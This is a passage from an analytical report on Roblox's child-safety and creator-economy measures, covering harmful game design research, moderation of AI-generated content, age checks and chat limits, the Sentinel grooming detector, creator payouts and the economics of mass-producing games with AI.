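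The study also shows how much a flag rate depends on what is counted. Roblox had masked at least part of 4.3% of the messages, about 800 times the flag rate in the California filing. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the filing counted three types of violation across all content, while the study counted every message in which Roblox had masked anything.

### Harm built into a game's rules

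Some harmful games contain no offensive picture or word. In *Harmful Design in the Metaverse and How to Mitigate it*, Kou and Gui (2023) analysed 54 Reddit discussions, with 4,618 comments, in which people linked a Roblox game's design to some harm. They identified four kinds of harmful design: pressuring players to spend money, designing social spaces without regard for children, letting players draw or display things without proper moderation, and building a game's whole setting around violent, prejudiced or extremist ideas.

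Whole-scene moderation should help most with drawings and displays, because the offence is visible. It is less suited to catching pressure to spend. One commenter described games rushed out to match a new film, where a prompt to spend Robux appeared every ten seconds. A snapshot would show an ordinary prompt, and a moderator would have to watch for a minute to notice the repetition. In another example, a player lost a round of a simple team game and reappeared in a room full of Nazi flags. A scan could recognise the flags, but only after a player had reached the room.

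Kou and Gui proposed "design moderation", which would assess how a game affects its players as well as what it contains. They suggested that users help write guidance on harmful design and judge the games that others report. This could work for questions such as whether a game's prices are manipulative, because experienced players may notice tricks that an outsider would miss. Involving users seems a poor way to handle sexual material, because many Roblox users are children.

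Creators can add harmful design to a game without meaning to. For *The Ecology of Harmful Design*, Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied 285 threads, with 11,378 comments, from a Reddit forum for people who make Roblox games. Inexperienced creators often used free models, which are ready-made objects shared by other people, and some contained hidden scripts. One creator found such a script moving players to random places. Another saw a window in their own game that kept asking them to buy something. Someone who directs an AI and cannot read its code would be in a similar position if the AI added a shared object with a hidden script.

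Harmful ideas can also develop gradually in a group. *Harmful Design in User-Generated Games and its Ethical and Governance Challenges* (Zhang, Moradzadeh and colleagues, 2024) examined how Roblox creators brainstorm together online. Zhang's *A Hierarchy of Responsibility for Harm Mitigation in Design of Video Games* gives an example from this research in which a plain model of a building grew into a simulation of the September 11 attacks. Zhang argues that moderation usually comes too late because it looks at published content and not at the earlier design process. With Build, Roblox could use the saved prompts to notice a game heading in this direction before anyone plays it, but it would have to monitor children's unfinished ideas.

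Kou, Hernandez and Gui (2025), in *the System is Made to Inherently Push Child Gambling in my Opinion*, interviewed 20 creators about child safety. The creators had seen gambling-like features, scams and sexual abuse, and they complained that Roblox left individual creators to do much of the moderation. Roblox also expects creators to investigate any sudden increase on its shutdown chart. Unlike a studio, the 10-year-old who made the forest game probably can't assign someone to do this.

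These studies are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but not of how common each kind is. People who discuss harmful games on Reddit or volunteer for interviews about making games are not typical of all players or creators. The Reddit discussions also date from 2022 or earlier, long before Roblox began to scan whole scenes.

### Content that a model produces during play

Content generated during play is the hardest to moderate because nobody can inspect it in advance. The rules in Roblox's *Games with Generative AI* depend on whose model the game uses. If a creator uses Roblox's own tools, Roblox checks both the player's request and the model's output, and blocks anything that breaks its rules. It does not punish a player whose innocent request produces a forbidden result. It also instructs its models to keep their output suitable for all ages, except that they may produce weapons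 in games rated for mild violence or above. If a creator connects an outside model, the creator must ensure that its output follows the rules and fits the game's rating. Text from an outside model must still pass through Roblox's chat system, which filters it.

Even a very good filter will miss some harmful replies if people talk to a model for long enough. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful and gets past the filter. A conversation of 100 replies then has about a 1% chance of containing one, so a million such conversations would include about 10,000 with a harmful reply. This calculation treats each reply separately, but a conversation can also become harmful through a series of messages that each look acceptable, as Kaushik and Hasan found with human chat.

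Roblox deals with this partly by keeping children out of long AI conversations. A game with "extended" AI interaction needs a Restricted label, which limits it to players aged 18 and over. Interaction counts as extended if the game's main purpose is to talk to an AI character without a time limit, or if the AI remembers a player's earlier conversations the next time they play, even if each conversation lasts only a few minutes.

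Suppose the forest game had an owl that used a model to answer questions. If the owl talked for a few minutes and then forgot everything, the game could keep a rating that lets children play. If it greeted a child the next day by mentioning their conversation about school, the game would need the adult label. Roblox does not explain why it treats memory so strictly, but a character that remembers children could encourage them to become attached to it, and could continue a harmful conversation over several days.

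The memory test is fairly clear, since a game either saves earlier conversations for the AI or it doesn't. It will sometimes be too strict, as with a shopkeeper that remembers only which sword a player likes. The time-limit test is easier to get around, because a creator could end each conversation after 30 minutes and let the player start another immediately. Roblox could still restrict such a game, because its definition of extended interaction includes games that players can use for continuous conversation. But it would first have to find the game, and it relies on creators to disclose AI interaction in the rating questionnaire.

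Games with AI characters must also tell players that they are talking to an AI, both at the start and throughout the session. If a player asks for medical or other professional advice, the game must direct them to an authoritative source, and if a player mentions self-harm, the AI must encourage them to seek help. The notice at the start is easy to add and check. Responding to mentions of self-harm is harder because the model has to recognise what a distressed child means, even when the child is vague or seems to be joking. A creator who uses an outside model would need to test its responses to many different messages before letting anyone play.

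## Age checks, chat limits and parental controls

Children on a platform like Roblox face danger from unsuitable content and from adults who use games to get to know them. Reviewing and moderating games mostly reduces the first danger, since an adult can approach a child even in a harmless game.

Adults who groom children, building up their trust in order to exploit them, tend to move the conversation off Roblox early. They ask for the child's username on a messaging app and continue there, where Roblox cannot filter the chat. RTÉ (2025), Ireland's public broadcaster, used test accounts posing as children aged 5, 9 and 13 and saw older players try to move younger ones to private messaging apps. Roblox's best chance to intervene is therefore before the first conversation or soon after it starts. It tries to do so by limiting who can chat with whom, which depends on knowing users' ages, and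 by searching chat for signs of grooming.

### From a face scan to an account

Until recently, Roblox relied mainly on the birth date a user typed in. It began requiring an age check for chat in December 2025 in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, and in January 2026 everywhere else it offers chat. The user looks into the device's camera, and software from the company Persona estimates their age. Users aged 13 or older can show an identity document instead (Roblox, 2025). A parent with a verified account can correct a child's age once.

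The result of the age check determines who the user can chat with. Since June 2026 it has also determined the user's account type, and therefore which games they can open. The table combines the chat limits that Roblox described to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, with the account rules in Roblox's guide for creators.

| Checked age | Account | Games | Text chat with strangers during a game |
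|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | Kids | Minimal or Mild | Off, but a parent can allow it with under-13s |
| 9 to 12 | Select | Up to Moderate | On, with under-16s |
| 13 to 15 | Select | Up to Moderate | On, with ages 9 to 17 |
| 16 to 17 | Full | All except Restricted | On, with ages 13 to 24 |
| 18 and over | Full | All | On, with ages 16 and over |

Voice chat starts at 13. Users who skip the check get a temporary account type based on their stated age, and they cannot chat.

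The account types protect children from unsuitable content but do not keep adults out of children's games. A 40-year-old with a full account can open a counting game made for six-year-olds and play with them. Only the chat limits stop the adult from talking to them.

These limits are weaker for older teenagers. Ofcom asked platforms to stop unknown adults from contacting anyone under 18, but a 16-year-old on Roblox can chat with a 24-year-old stranger. Some overlap between age groups lets people who turn 18 stay in touch with slightly younger players, but Roblox already has an exception for people who know each other, called Trusted Friends, so it is hard to see why strangers need the overlap too. When Roblox introduced that exception, an adult could add a teenager only by scanning a code in person or by using a phone number. A phone number is weaker evidence of a real friendship, because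 two people can exchange numbers without meeting.

Parents can adjust many of these settings once they link their account to the child's. They can limit spending and screen time, see the child's friends and choose who may message the child. In 2026 Roblox extended some controls, letting parents block individual games and manage direct chat until the child turns 16. After that, parents can still see the child's friends, screen time and spending but can change little.

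The default settings probably matter more than the controls, since many parents will never open the dashboard. A seven-year-old cannot chat until a parent turns chat on, while a nine-year-old who has passed the age check can chat until a parent turns it off. Roblox has at least left less work for parents who want to block unsuitable games. Roblox (2026) told shareholders in its second-quarter letter that Kids and Select accounts could open about 30,000 games. That is still far too many for a parent to look through, but the full platform has millions.

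### Errors and workarounds

Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026) gives an average error of 1.4 years in age estimates for users under 18, based on tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme in the UK. Roblox's chief safety officer had earlier described the estimates as accurate "within one to two years" for people aged 5 to 25, according to PC Gamer. A rough calculation can estimate how often the software puts someone on the wrong side of an age limit, which the average error does not show.

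If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the user's true age, an average error of 1.4 years implies a standard deviation of about 1.75 years (1.4 × √(π/2)). Someone aged fifteen and a half would then have a 39% chance of getting an estimate of 16 or over, which would give them a full account. A child who had just turned 12 would have about a 1% chance. Someone who had just turned 18 would have about a 13% chance of getting an estimate under 16, which would let them chat with children as young as nine. Real errors may not follow this curve, and they could be larger for some faces or in poor light.

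Facial age estimation is much better at telling a 40-year-old from a 10-year-old than at sorting teenagers by age. The overlapping chat groups make small errors less serious. If the software mistakes a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old, the oldest stranger that child can chat with is 17 instead of 15.

People who get around the check are a bigger problem. In its reply to Ofcom, Roblox acknowledged that users can borrow someone else's account or share a device with a sibling. A face scan shows only who was in front of the camera on the day of the scan. An adult who later takes over a child's account is in some ways harder to stop than before the checks began, because Roblox now treats that adult as a confirmed child and lets them chat with other children.

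Roblox looks for users whose behaviour doesn't match their checked age. It considers the games they play, their network of friends and what they buy, according to Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026). If a nine-year-old's account starts to look like an adult's, Roblox may ask for another check. This should work fairly well for a father who uses his daughter's tablet in the evenings. It seems less likely to catch an adult who wants to meet children, because that person has good reason to play children's games and befriend them.

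### What independent testers found

The best-documented tests of contact between adults and children are in *A digital playground* (2025), by the research company Revealing Reality. Researchers created accounts with stated ages of 5, 9, 10, 13 and over 40. The adult account could befriend the five-year-old's account, talk to it in public game chat and ask for its Snapchat details in thinly disguised language. It could also invite the child's account into a private room and lock the door. The 10-year-old's account could enter a sexualised hotel game rated Mild.

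When the company repeated the exercise in August and September, it found that content had improved, but safeguards against adults contacting children had improved much less. Revealing Reality's *Four months on* (2025) reported that the worst games had disappeared or were closed to under-17s, and that chat filters were stricter. But adults could still register as children, and an adult account could still talk privately to a 13-year-old's account and exchange contact details by voice.

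In both tests, the researchers' accounts spoke only to one another. This was the ethical choice, but it means the tests show what Roblox allowed, not how often adults approached children. The Irish Examiner's *Risks to children playing Roblox 'deeply disturbing', say researchers* carried Roblox's reply to the first test. The company accepted that there were "bad actors" but said the problem went beyond Roblox and needed governments and the whole industry to act. It also described age verification for under-13s as a challenge for the industry. Nine months after the first test, Roblox was requiring age checks from everyone who wanted to chat, including children under 13.

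That requirement closed the main route Revealing Reality had used, so the 2025 results no longer accurately describe who can chat with whom. They still show how people get contact details past a filter, which an age check does not prevent.

According to a complaint about Roblox from advocacy groups, reported by Fortune (2026), researchers from one of the groups, Fairplay, used under-13 test accounts in February 2026, a month after the chat requirement took effect. They could chat freely with strangers and saw sexual references and racial slurs within minutes. This is evidence that the filters were failing, but not necessarily that adults were getting past the age checks, because Roblox deliberately lets a 12-year-old chat with strangers aged up to 15. A more informative test would measure how often an adult can obtain and keep an account that Roblox classifies as a child's.

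### How Sentinel looks for grooming

When an adult does reach a child through chat, Roblox relies partly on Sentinel, an early-warning system it released as open source in August 2025. Sentinel looks for patterns that develop slowly, which the chat filter often misses. Roblox (2025) describes in fair detail how the system works.

Sentinel converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning, and compares it with two collections of earlier chat. One contains ordinary conversation from users with long, clean records. The other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment. A message closer to the harmful examples gets a higher risk score, and Sentinel ignores messages that resemble neither collection. "Where are you from?" would score as risky because groomers often ask it, but children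 ask each other this too, so one such message is not enough to trigger a review.

Sentinel then analyzes the distribution of a user's scores, because an average can hide a few dangerous messages among many harmless ones. Suppose two players each send 100 messages with an average risk score of 0.10. Half of the first player's messages score 0.08 and half score 0.12. The second player sends 95 messages that score 0.06 and five that score 0.86. Skewness, which measures how far a few extreme values stretch a distribution to one side, is 0 for the first player and about 4.1 for the second.

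Sentinel doesn't flag people merely for being talkative, because a player who sent ten times as many messages with the same mix of harmless and dangerous ones would have the same skewness. Skewness alone would miss someone whose messages were half harmless and half dangerous, since that distribution is symmetrical. Sentinel also flags users whose chat closely matches the harmful examples overall, which should catch that person.

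Human analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, review the flagged cases. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel contributed to about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such cases. It accounted for 35% of the cases Roblox detected in that period, and later for nearly 70%.

The number of reports does not show how many were useful. In a May 2026 letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned the quality of its reports, Roblox (2026) described a workshop with NCMEC where staff reviewed past reports. Some had labelled people as victims when they were probably bystanders. Roblox has since changed its reporting threshold to send fewer reports that police can't act on, so a drop in the number of reports could be a good sign.

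Sentinel cannot monitor a conversation once it moves to another app, so it is important to catch requests for contact details. Roblox's separate detector for personal information should help, because it covers requests as well as disclosures. ROOST, an organisation that shares open-source safety tools, gives the example of asking someone which school they go to. The question contains no personal details, so a filter that looked only for those would miss it.

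### How many users Roblox has checked

Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) reported that 64% of Roblox's daily users had completed an age check by the end of September 2026. The share was 75% in the US and the UK and 80% in Australia. It was above 80% for users aged 13 to 17, although Roblox can only guess the ages of people it has not checked. Roblox's long-term goal is 90%.

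Multiplying these shares by the number of daily users gives an estimate of how many people are on each side. The estimate is rough because the shares are from the end of each quarter and the user numbers are quarterly averages.

| Quarter | Daily users | Share checked | Checked users | Unchecked users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 132 million | 51% | 67 million | 65 million |
| Q2 2026 | 123 million | 57% | 70 million | 53 million |
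| Q3 2026 | 138 million | 64% | 88 million | 50 million |

The share of users who had been checked rose by six percentage points in the second quarter, but their number rose by only about 3 million. If the number of unchecked users had stayed at 65 million, the share would have been 52%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from unchecked users playing less or leaving. The third quarter's increase is stronger evidence of progress, because Roblox gained about 18 million checked users.

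About 50 million daily Roblox users still had no age check. They cannot chat, so they are not an obvious grooming risk on the platform itself. But an unchecked child whose stated age is too high may get a less protective account, and an unchecked adult can still play alongside children.

### The fall in daily users

Roblox had 152 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, 144 million in the fourth, according to Outlook Respawn, and 123 million by the second quarter of 2026. Age checks don't explain the whole decline, because the first 8 million of it came before Roblox began requiring them for chat worldwide. The decline also followed an exceptional summer in which *Grow a Garden* and *Steal a Brainrot* became huge hits.

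Russia banned Roblox in December 2025 and let it return in June 2026. Roblox told shareholders that the ban reduced yearly growth in daily users by about three percentage points in the second quarter. Roblox had roughly 112 million daily users a year earlier, so the reduction equals 3 to 4 million people, or about a sixth of the 21 million decline since the end of 2025. The effect may be somewhat larger if Roblox's Russian audience grew during 2025.

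Age checks probably explain much of the rest of the slowdown. Roblox said in its first-quarter letter that the checks had slowed the arrival of new users and made chat less lively even for people who had passed, but it gave no separate figure for their effect. Executives might also prefer to tell investors that growth slowed because of a safety measure rather than because players lost interest in the games. Roblox could produce a better estimate by comparing the three countries where the checks began in December with similar countries where they began a month later.

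The number of daily users partly recovered in the third quarter even as the share of users whose age had been checked rose. Age checks have therefore not caused a permanent decline, although Russia's return contributed to the recovery.

The chat limits may also have made children less safe in some ways. Roblox reported that communication on its platform fell after the checks began, and that it believes a significant share of friends who play together talk through other services. If two classmates move to a messaging app because they can't chat on Roblox, they lose Roblox's filters and get used to the kind of app a groomer would want to move them to.

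Roblox is trying to bring these conversations back. It has added Quick Words, a set of ready-made phrases for coordinating play, which users sent more than 5 million times a day in July. The phrases are unusually safe because nobody can use them to ask for a phone number. Roblox also plans voice calls and optional video chat between friends. These would keep more conversations where Roblox can monitor them, but live video would weaken one of its stronger protections, the block on sending pictures or video in chat.

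### Privacy

The obvious objection to age checks is that a company should not need to scan a child's face before the child can talk to friends. If the scan leaks, the child can't change their face the way they could change a password. Identity documents are even more sensitive because they link an account to a named person. Estimating age from behaviour also means continuously analysing what children play, what they buy and whom they know.

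Roblox's main answer is that Persona deletes the images and video immediately after processing them. Users and parents largely have to trust that this happens, and the promise covers face scans but not identity documents. In its announcement, Roblox also quoted the head of the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, who called the system "privacy preserving", but companies usually choose favourable quotations for their announcements.

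Roblox also described the checks as completely optional when it introduced them, since users who did not want to chat could skip them. They are now less optional, because users also need a check to get a full account or publish a game. A 17-year-old who refuses has to stay in an account meant for younger players.

Stronger privacy rules can also mean that fewer children have their age checked. Roblox reported that fewer users complete the check in countries where the law requires a parent's consent for a face scan. After it changed its consent process in some countries, the share of users in Indonesia who completed the check rose by at least 10 percentage points in one quarter. The case for face scans seems strongest for separating adults from young children, where the scans are fairly accurate and the possible harm is severe, and weaker for deciding whether someone is 15 or 16.

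### Children who make games

By the end of October 2026, Roblox had extended Build to a fourth country, Thailand. A nine-year-old who uses Build is both a player and a creator, but Roblox designed most of its protections for players.

The Kids and Select catalogues protect children who play other people's games, but not children who are making their own. When a 10-year-old asks the AI for a scarier forest, the child is the first person to see the result. The only safeguards before then are the prompt filter and the model's own refusals.

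The chat limits apply to the account, so they still cover a child who creates a game. A 10-year-old can chat only with under-16s, while an unreviewed Build game is open by default only to players aged 16 and over. The child therefore can't chat with most of the game's players, which is frustrating but protects the child. Older creators have less protection from their own players. A 15-year-old can chat with players aged 16 and 17, and a 16-year-old can chat with players aged up to 24, who can easily start a conversation by praising the game.

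Roblox requires people who make games together in Studio to pass an age check and be of a similar age, so an adult can't simply offer to help a child with a project there. Each Build game has a single creator, so this problem doesn't arise inside the tool. But children who get serious about making games may look for advice on outside forums and chat services, where these limits don't apply.

Adult creators can also use a popular game to attract children. Roblox said in 2025 that it would stop creators from posting social media links inside games and require an age check to open such links on profiles. Both measures make it harder for creators to lead young fans to another service.

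Parents have more control over the games their children play than over the games their children make. Roblox's parental controls cover games, chat, friends, spending and screen time, but the company does not list a control for approving a child's game before it is published. Parents can already approve a particular game for their child to play, so Roblox could sensibly add a similar control for games that under-13s want to publish.

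## How creators are paid and which games are shown

A popular Roblox game can earn its creator real money. Roblox sets the creator's share of each purchase, and its recommendations determine which games get enough players to sell anything. Both influence what people make, and their influence grows as AI makes it cheaper to produce games in bulk.

### From a player's purchase to a creator's payout

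Suppose the creator of the forest game sells a pass, which gives a player a permanent extra such as faster running, for 1,000 Robux. At the basic price of $5 for 500 Robux that Nielsen and Chia recorded, the player pays $10. The creator receives 70% of the Robux, or 700, and can spend them on the platform or convert them to money through the Developer Exchange. Roblox raised the standard exchange rate from $3.50 to $3.80 per 1,000 Robux, according to its *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). If the creator converts all 700 Robux at the new rate, they get $2.66 of the player's $10.

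The exchange rate costs the creator more than the 30% fee does. On a sale of 1,000 Robux, Roblox keeps 300 as its fee, for which the player paid $3. The creator gets the other 700, which cost the player $7, and Roblox buys them back for $2.66, which is $4.34 less.

Roblox does not keep all of the difference. Roblox estimated where each dollar spent in a game went at the end of 2024, before it raised the rate:

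| Use of the money | Share of each dollar |
|---|---|
| Creator, through the Developer Exchange | 25% |
| Creator, through rewards for engagement | 3% |
| App stores and payment processing | 22% |
| Hosting, moderation and support | 18% |
| Investment in the platform | 15% |
| Roblox's other costs and profit | 17% |

The company sums this up by saying that 67% of spending "supports or goes to developers", which counts app store fees and server costs as support. That description is generous, but a creator who sold a game elsewhere would have to pay many of these costs. TechSpot's *Roblox's top creators are making $65 million a year* (2026) reports that developers typically keep 70% or more of a sale on Steam, a large store for PC games. However, Steam does not run their multiplayer servers or moderate their players.

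Roblox's engagement rewards depend on how people who spend money on the platform use a game each day. A creator can earn them without selling anything, which slightly reduces the pressure to fill a game with offers. But the rewards are a small part of creators' income, and a game for young children with no money to spend would earn little from them.

To cash out, a creator must be at least 13 and have earned 30,000 Robux, which Tubefilter (2026) valued at about $114. Players would have to spend roughly $430 on passes before a new creator reached that minimum. Our 10-year-old could earn Robux from the forest game but would have to wait three years to turn them into money.

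Since June 2026, Roblox has paid creators a higher rate of $5.40 per 1,000 Robux when age-checked US adults spend money in eligible games. At that rate, the same pass would earn its creator $3.78. Roblox (2026) said it wanted to reward "novel games" for older players, and that US users aged 18 to 34 bring in over 50% more money than those under 18. If that gap held in an eligible game, an adult player would bring the creator more than twice as much money as a child. This gives creators a strong reason to make games for adults.

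Creators have less reason to make original games if copied ones can easily qualify for the same pay rate. According to Roblox's *U.S. 18+ exchange rate*, eligibility for the rate depends mainly on how the player's character is built. For example, a game that uses Roblox's standard avatars must use the version with 15 body parts, not the older one with six. A copied game could meet this requirement by changing a setting, but one user on Roblox's forum wrote that some fighting games in development would need thousands of animations reworked.

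### Who earns the most

Creators received about $1.7 billion through the Developer Exchange in the year to June 2026, roughly 50% more than the year before. TechSpot reported the average payouts below. The last column is an estimate of each group's share of the total, based on its average payout multiplied by its number of accounts. Each group includes the ones above it.

| Creator accounts | Average, 2024 | Average, year to June 2026 | Share of payouts, year to June 2026 |
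|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | $33.9 million | $65.7 million | 39% |
| Top 100 | $6 million | $10.8 million | 64% |
| Top 1,000 | $820,000 | $1.4 million | 82% |

More than 42,000 creators took part in the program, and the median participant received about $1,500, or $125 a month. Many of the top accounts belong to studios, so their earnings are often divided among a team.

Creators outside the top 1,000 shared about $300 million, an average of roughly $7,000 each. In 2024 they shared about $100 million, or $4,400 each. The median does not reflect this increase because the typical participant has not benefited from it.

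These figures also exclude most people who earn anything on Roblox. In 2024, about 24,500 creators took part in the exchange program, out of what Roblox called "millions of creators monetizing". Even if "millions" meant only two million, that is about 1%.

### Children's unpaid work

Critics have accused Roblox of building its business on child labour. Nielsen and Chia cite a 2022 Guardian article by Simon Parkin in which several well-known Roblox developers described losing their teenage years to overwork and burnout. They also quote Stef Corazza, then head of Roblox Studio, who told Eurogamer in 2024, in reply to the criticism, that the company offered people anywhere "the capability to get a job". He imagined a 15-year-old in an Indonesian slum who could earn a living with only a laptop.

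This has surely happened to someone, but it is unlikely given the payout figures. A better defence is that most children who make games do it for fun, learn something, pay nothing for servers, and are free to stop. That seems right for a child with one small game, but it is less convincing for a teenager who works long hours on a game that earns Roblox a lot of money, or who takes commissions from older developers without a contract.

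The line between fun and work is also less clear than the defence assumes. Roblox sells a currency, Robux, that children want, and lets them work for it if they can't buy it. Almost all the creators Nielsen and Chia interviewed had started so that they could afford to play. One searched YouTube for ways to earn Robux after their parents refused to give them any.

AI creation weakens the objection about long hours, because a child can make a simple game in an afternoon. But it gives Roblox another way to earn money from young creators, who may buy extra prompts and then advertising. Mobilegamer.biz reported that over 70 of the 100 games where players spent the most Robux ran sponsored ads. To its credit, Roblox publishes the median payout on its creator page, but showing children that figure before they pay to promote a game would be fairer still.

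### Why ranking works like a rule

Over 90% of Roblox's traffic began on its Home page in 2025, according to VentureBeat. Players can also find a game through search, a link or a friend, but few games become popular without appearing in Home's "Recommended For You" suggestions. Roblox can therefore discourage a type of game by recommending it less, without banning it.

Before June 2026, Roblox's recommendations relied mainly on how players behaved in their first seven days with a game. Roblox began testing longer periods in April and extended the period to 28 days in June. Roblox's *Recommended For You Algorithm Improvements That Better Value Long-Term Retention* explains that the system now evaluates day 1, days 2 to 7 and days 8 to 28 separately. For each period, it measures how long people play, on how many days, how often they deliberately play with others, and how often and how much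 they spend. It also measures whether people who see a game go on to play it, and whether they leave soon after first opening it.

A system that ranks games only by playtime can reverse the order of two games depending on the length of the period it measures. Suppose players spend 40 minutes a day in one game for three days and then never return, while in another they play for 15 minutes every other day for four weeks. After seven days, the first game has 120 minutes of playtime per player and the second has 60. After 28 days, the first still has 120, while the second has 210.

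Roblox's *Optimizing Discovery* (2026) explains the change on the grounds that a system that overvalued early activity could favour games that attracted clicks with exciting thumbnails and then disappointed people. GamesRadar+'s *Roblox value tanks 72% as viral hits dry up* described executives as trying to get rid of "clickbait-y, or kind of cash grabby-type games".

Creators worried most about new games. The system scores a game only on players who arrive through the recommendations, so advertising can't directly improve its score. One creator asked how a new game could get good results without being recommended first. Roblox partly addresses this with an "explore" phase, in which it shows a game to some players, followed by an "expand" phase if they respond well. The day-1 results also give the system some information about a game before a month has passed.

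Games for a small audience may have a more lasting problem. The maker of a complex historical game said that most players left early but the rest stayed for a long time and spent a lot. The maker also said that the game's recommendations had fallen by almost half since late February, although its results had not changed. Roblox did not announce its tests until April, so something else may have caused the early part of the fall. The worry is still reasonable, because averages can make a game that a few people love look worse than one that many people mildly enjoy.

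### Effects on players and spending

Roblox said that the new system increased daily users and engagement in tests and did a "significantly better job" of finding games that retain players. It published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gains were.

Roblox's financial results are only a rough guide to the effect on spending. Mobilegamer.biz reported that bookings, roughly what players spent during the quarter, fell 12% to $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Roblox expected them to fall 10 to 15% in the fourth. Third-quarter revenue still rose 16%, but much of the increase came from earlier purchases, because Roblox spreads the revenue from many purchases over the average time that paying users stay, which was 27 months in late 2025.

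The ranking change may explain part of the fall in bookings, since it moved recommendations away from games that made money quickly. However, daily users fell by 9% over the same year, so bookings per user fell by only about 3%. Age checks and the end of the previous summer's hits also reduced activity, and user numbers grew fastest in markets such as India and Japan, where people may spend less. The fall in bookings therefore doesn't show that the ranking change lost the platform much money.

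Roblox's next step suggests that it was at least concerned about spending. In *Boost Your Discovery by Building Games People Want to Play*, Ciancutti, the company's chief growth officer, told creators that Roblox was testing another update, which it expected to launch in late August or early September. Ciancutti said that games with both strong retention and strong sales might be recommended more widely, while games with only one of these would still appear, but perhaps less often. This would give creators who had chosen not to sell much in a popular game a reason to sell more.

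### Can ranking keep bad games out of view?

Roblox did not mention AI when it explained the June change. But its chief executive, David Baszucki, told investors in October that discovery was among the things that mattered most "when anyone can create a game", as Takahashi reported. On this view, the number of poor games people publish matters less, because players will stop returning to them and the system will stop recommending them.

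This should work fairly well against boring games. It does not hide games just because they were made with AI, and it should not. Baszucki said that two hits of the third quarter, *Break and Steal an Egg* and *Huss Valley*, were "created almost entirely with AI". Their success shows that AI-made games can pass Roblox's test of popularity, but it does not show how much human effort went into choosing and refining the ideas.

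A low rank also leaves a game online. An adult who makes a game to meet children can send them the link without Roblox recommending it. Unpopular games can also reach many people in total. If each of the 70,000 games made with Build had only 20 plays, they would total 1.4 million plays. The system can detect that players dislike a new game only by sending some players into it.

The more serious problem is that people may keep returning to a game that harms them, and none of the signals Roblox listed in June measures harm. *Steal an Egg* rewarded players for watching endless clips, which could well have increased its playtime. (It may be the same game as *Break and Steal an Egg*, but near-identical titles are common on Roblox.) Roblox had to restrict such games through a separate rule, because a ranking based on engagement would tend to place them higher.

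Spending creates a similar problem. The sales pressure that Kou and Gui found in some games could raise spending per player, and so improve a game's rank, unless it drove players away. Ciancutti advised creators to make purchases optional and fair, but the system records only that a child spent 400 Robux, not whether the child was delighted or gave in after repeated requests.

Roblox could improve safety by adding signals such as refund requests and player reports to its ranking. It should count only confirmed reports, because rival creators could otherwise easily use false reports to push each other's games down.

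### The economics of mass production

Nielsen and Chia studied what happens when creators treat games as a gamble. They contacted 97 people through three Discord servers for Roblox developers and interviewed the 17 who agreed. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes each and took place between November 2024 and January 2025. The participants were aged 13 to 24 and lived in 12 countries. They included programmers, a voice actor, a clothing designer and people who ran whole projects.

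Many participants preferred a fixed payment to a share of a game's income because they expected most games to fail. Some bought ready-made parts or did commissions to earn money quickly, and put off the games they wanted to make. All the participants brought up copying. One programmer bought two supposedly different systems for a military game and found that their code was nearly identical. Another participant thought that Roblox would protect its biggest games from copies but that medium-sized developers had little chance of getting help.

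The researchers conclude that uncertain income and Roblox's large share push creators towards quick, derivative games. The interviews make this plausible but are weaker evidence of how common it is. The researchers recruited on servers where people look for paid work, so participants could be expected to think about games in terms of payment. The study did not measure how many games are copies or compare Roblox with a platform that pays more. It took place long before Build, so it describes mass production when people still had to assemble the games themselves.

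AI could make it profitable to produce many games even if almost all of them fail. Suppose that one game in 2,000 becomes a hit and earns its creator $20,000, while the others earn nothing. The average game then earns $20,000 ÷ 2,000 = $10. If each game costs $200 to make, a producer loses an average of $190 per game. If AI reduces the cost to $2, the producer makes an average profit of $8 per game.

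Making a profit is still a gamble. Someone who published 2,000 games at $2 each would spend $4,000 and have about a 63% chance of at least one hit, while someone who published one game would almost certainly earn nothing. Low production costs therefore favour people who can afford to publish in bulk, and a child with a single game competes with them for attention.

It also attracts more producers. Players have limited time and money, so the number of hits may not grow with the number of games. If the number of hits stayed the same, producers would have a reason to keep making games until there was only one hit for every 10,000 games and the average game earned $2. Roblox would then have to check five times as many games for the same number of hits.

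Platform rules can reduce the profit either by raising the cost of each game or by lowering what it can expect to earn.

| Situation | Average earnings per game | Cost per game | Profit per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | $10 | $200 | −$190 |
| Made with AI | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| Made with AI, with a publishing fee that costs $3 on average | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Made with AI, with ranking that allows one hit in 10,000 | $2 | $2 | $0 |

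If 30% of the games are permanently removed, the expected loss from Roblox's refundable fee is $3, which would not be enough here. Ranking has a larger effect because it reduces the chance of the one result that makes the business worthwhile. The 28-day view should help if mass-produced games lose their players within a week or two, but it will help less once AI can cheaply make games that people play for a month.

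Withholding payment could also work. Roblox lets creators cash out only Robux they earned in compliance with its rules. If it caught four out of five copied hits before paying their creators, the average game would again earn $2. Honest creators would lose nothing unless Roblox withheld their pay by mistake, but Roblox would have to recognise copies, including copies of small developers' games. Roblox said in its *Creator Roadmap 2026* (2026) that it was considering how to protect original content.

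### How app builders earn money

App builders such as Lovable and Replit mostly charge people for building, through subscriptions and credits that creators use up as the AI works. They typically earn this money before an app has any visitors. A company that charges $25 a month would earn that amount whether a customer makes a booking page that a hairdresser uses every day or an app that leaks its users' addresses.

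An app-building platform may earn more from a faulty app for a while, because customers use more credits each time they try to fix a problem. This gain is limited because frustrated customers leave, and businesses are unlikely to keep paying for a service known for unsafe software. Hosting fees also give the platform some interest in whether people use an app. But visitors harmed by an app are usually not the platform's customers, so they can't punish it by cancelling a subscription.

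In its main business, Roblox earns almost nothing from a game that nobody plays, so it has a good reason to keep junk out of its recommendations. But it earns a great deal from a popular game, and removing one that harms its players means giving up that income. Build also gives Roblox some of the app builders' incentive, because Roblox can sell a creator extra prompts for a game that nobody plays.

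## Stopping phishing and scam sites made with app builders

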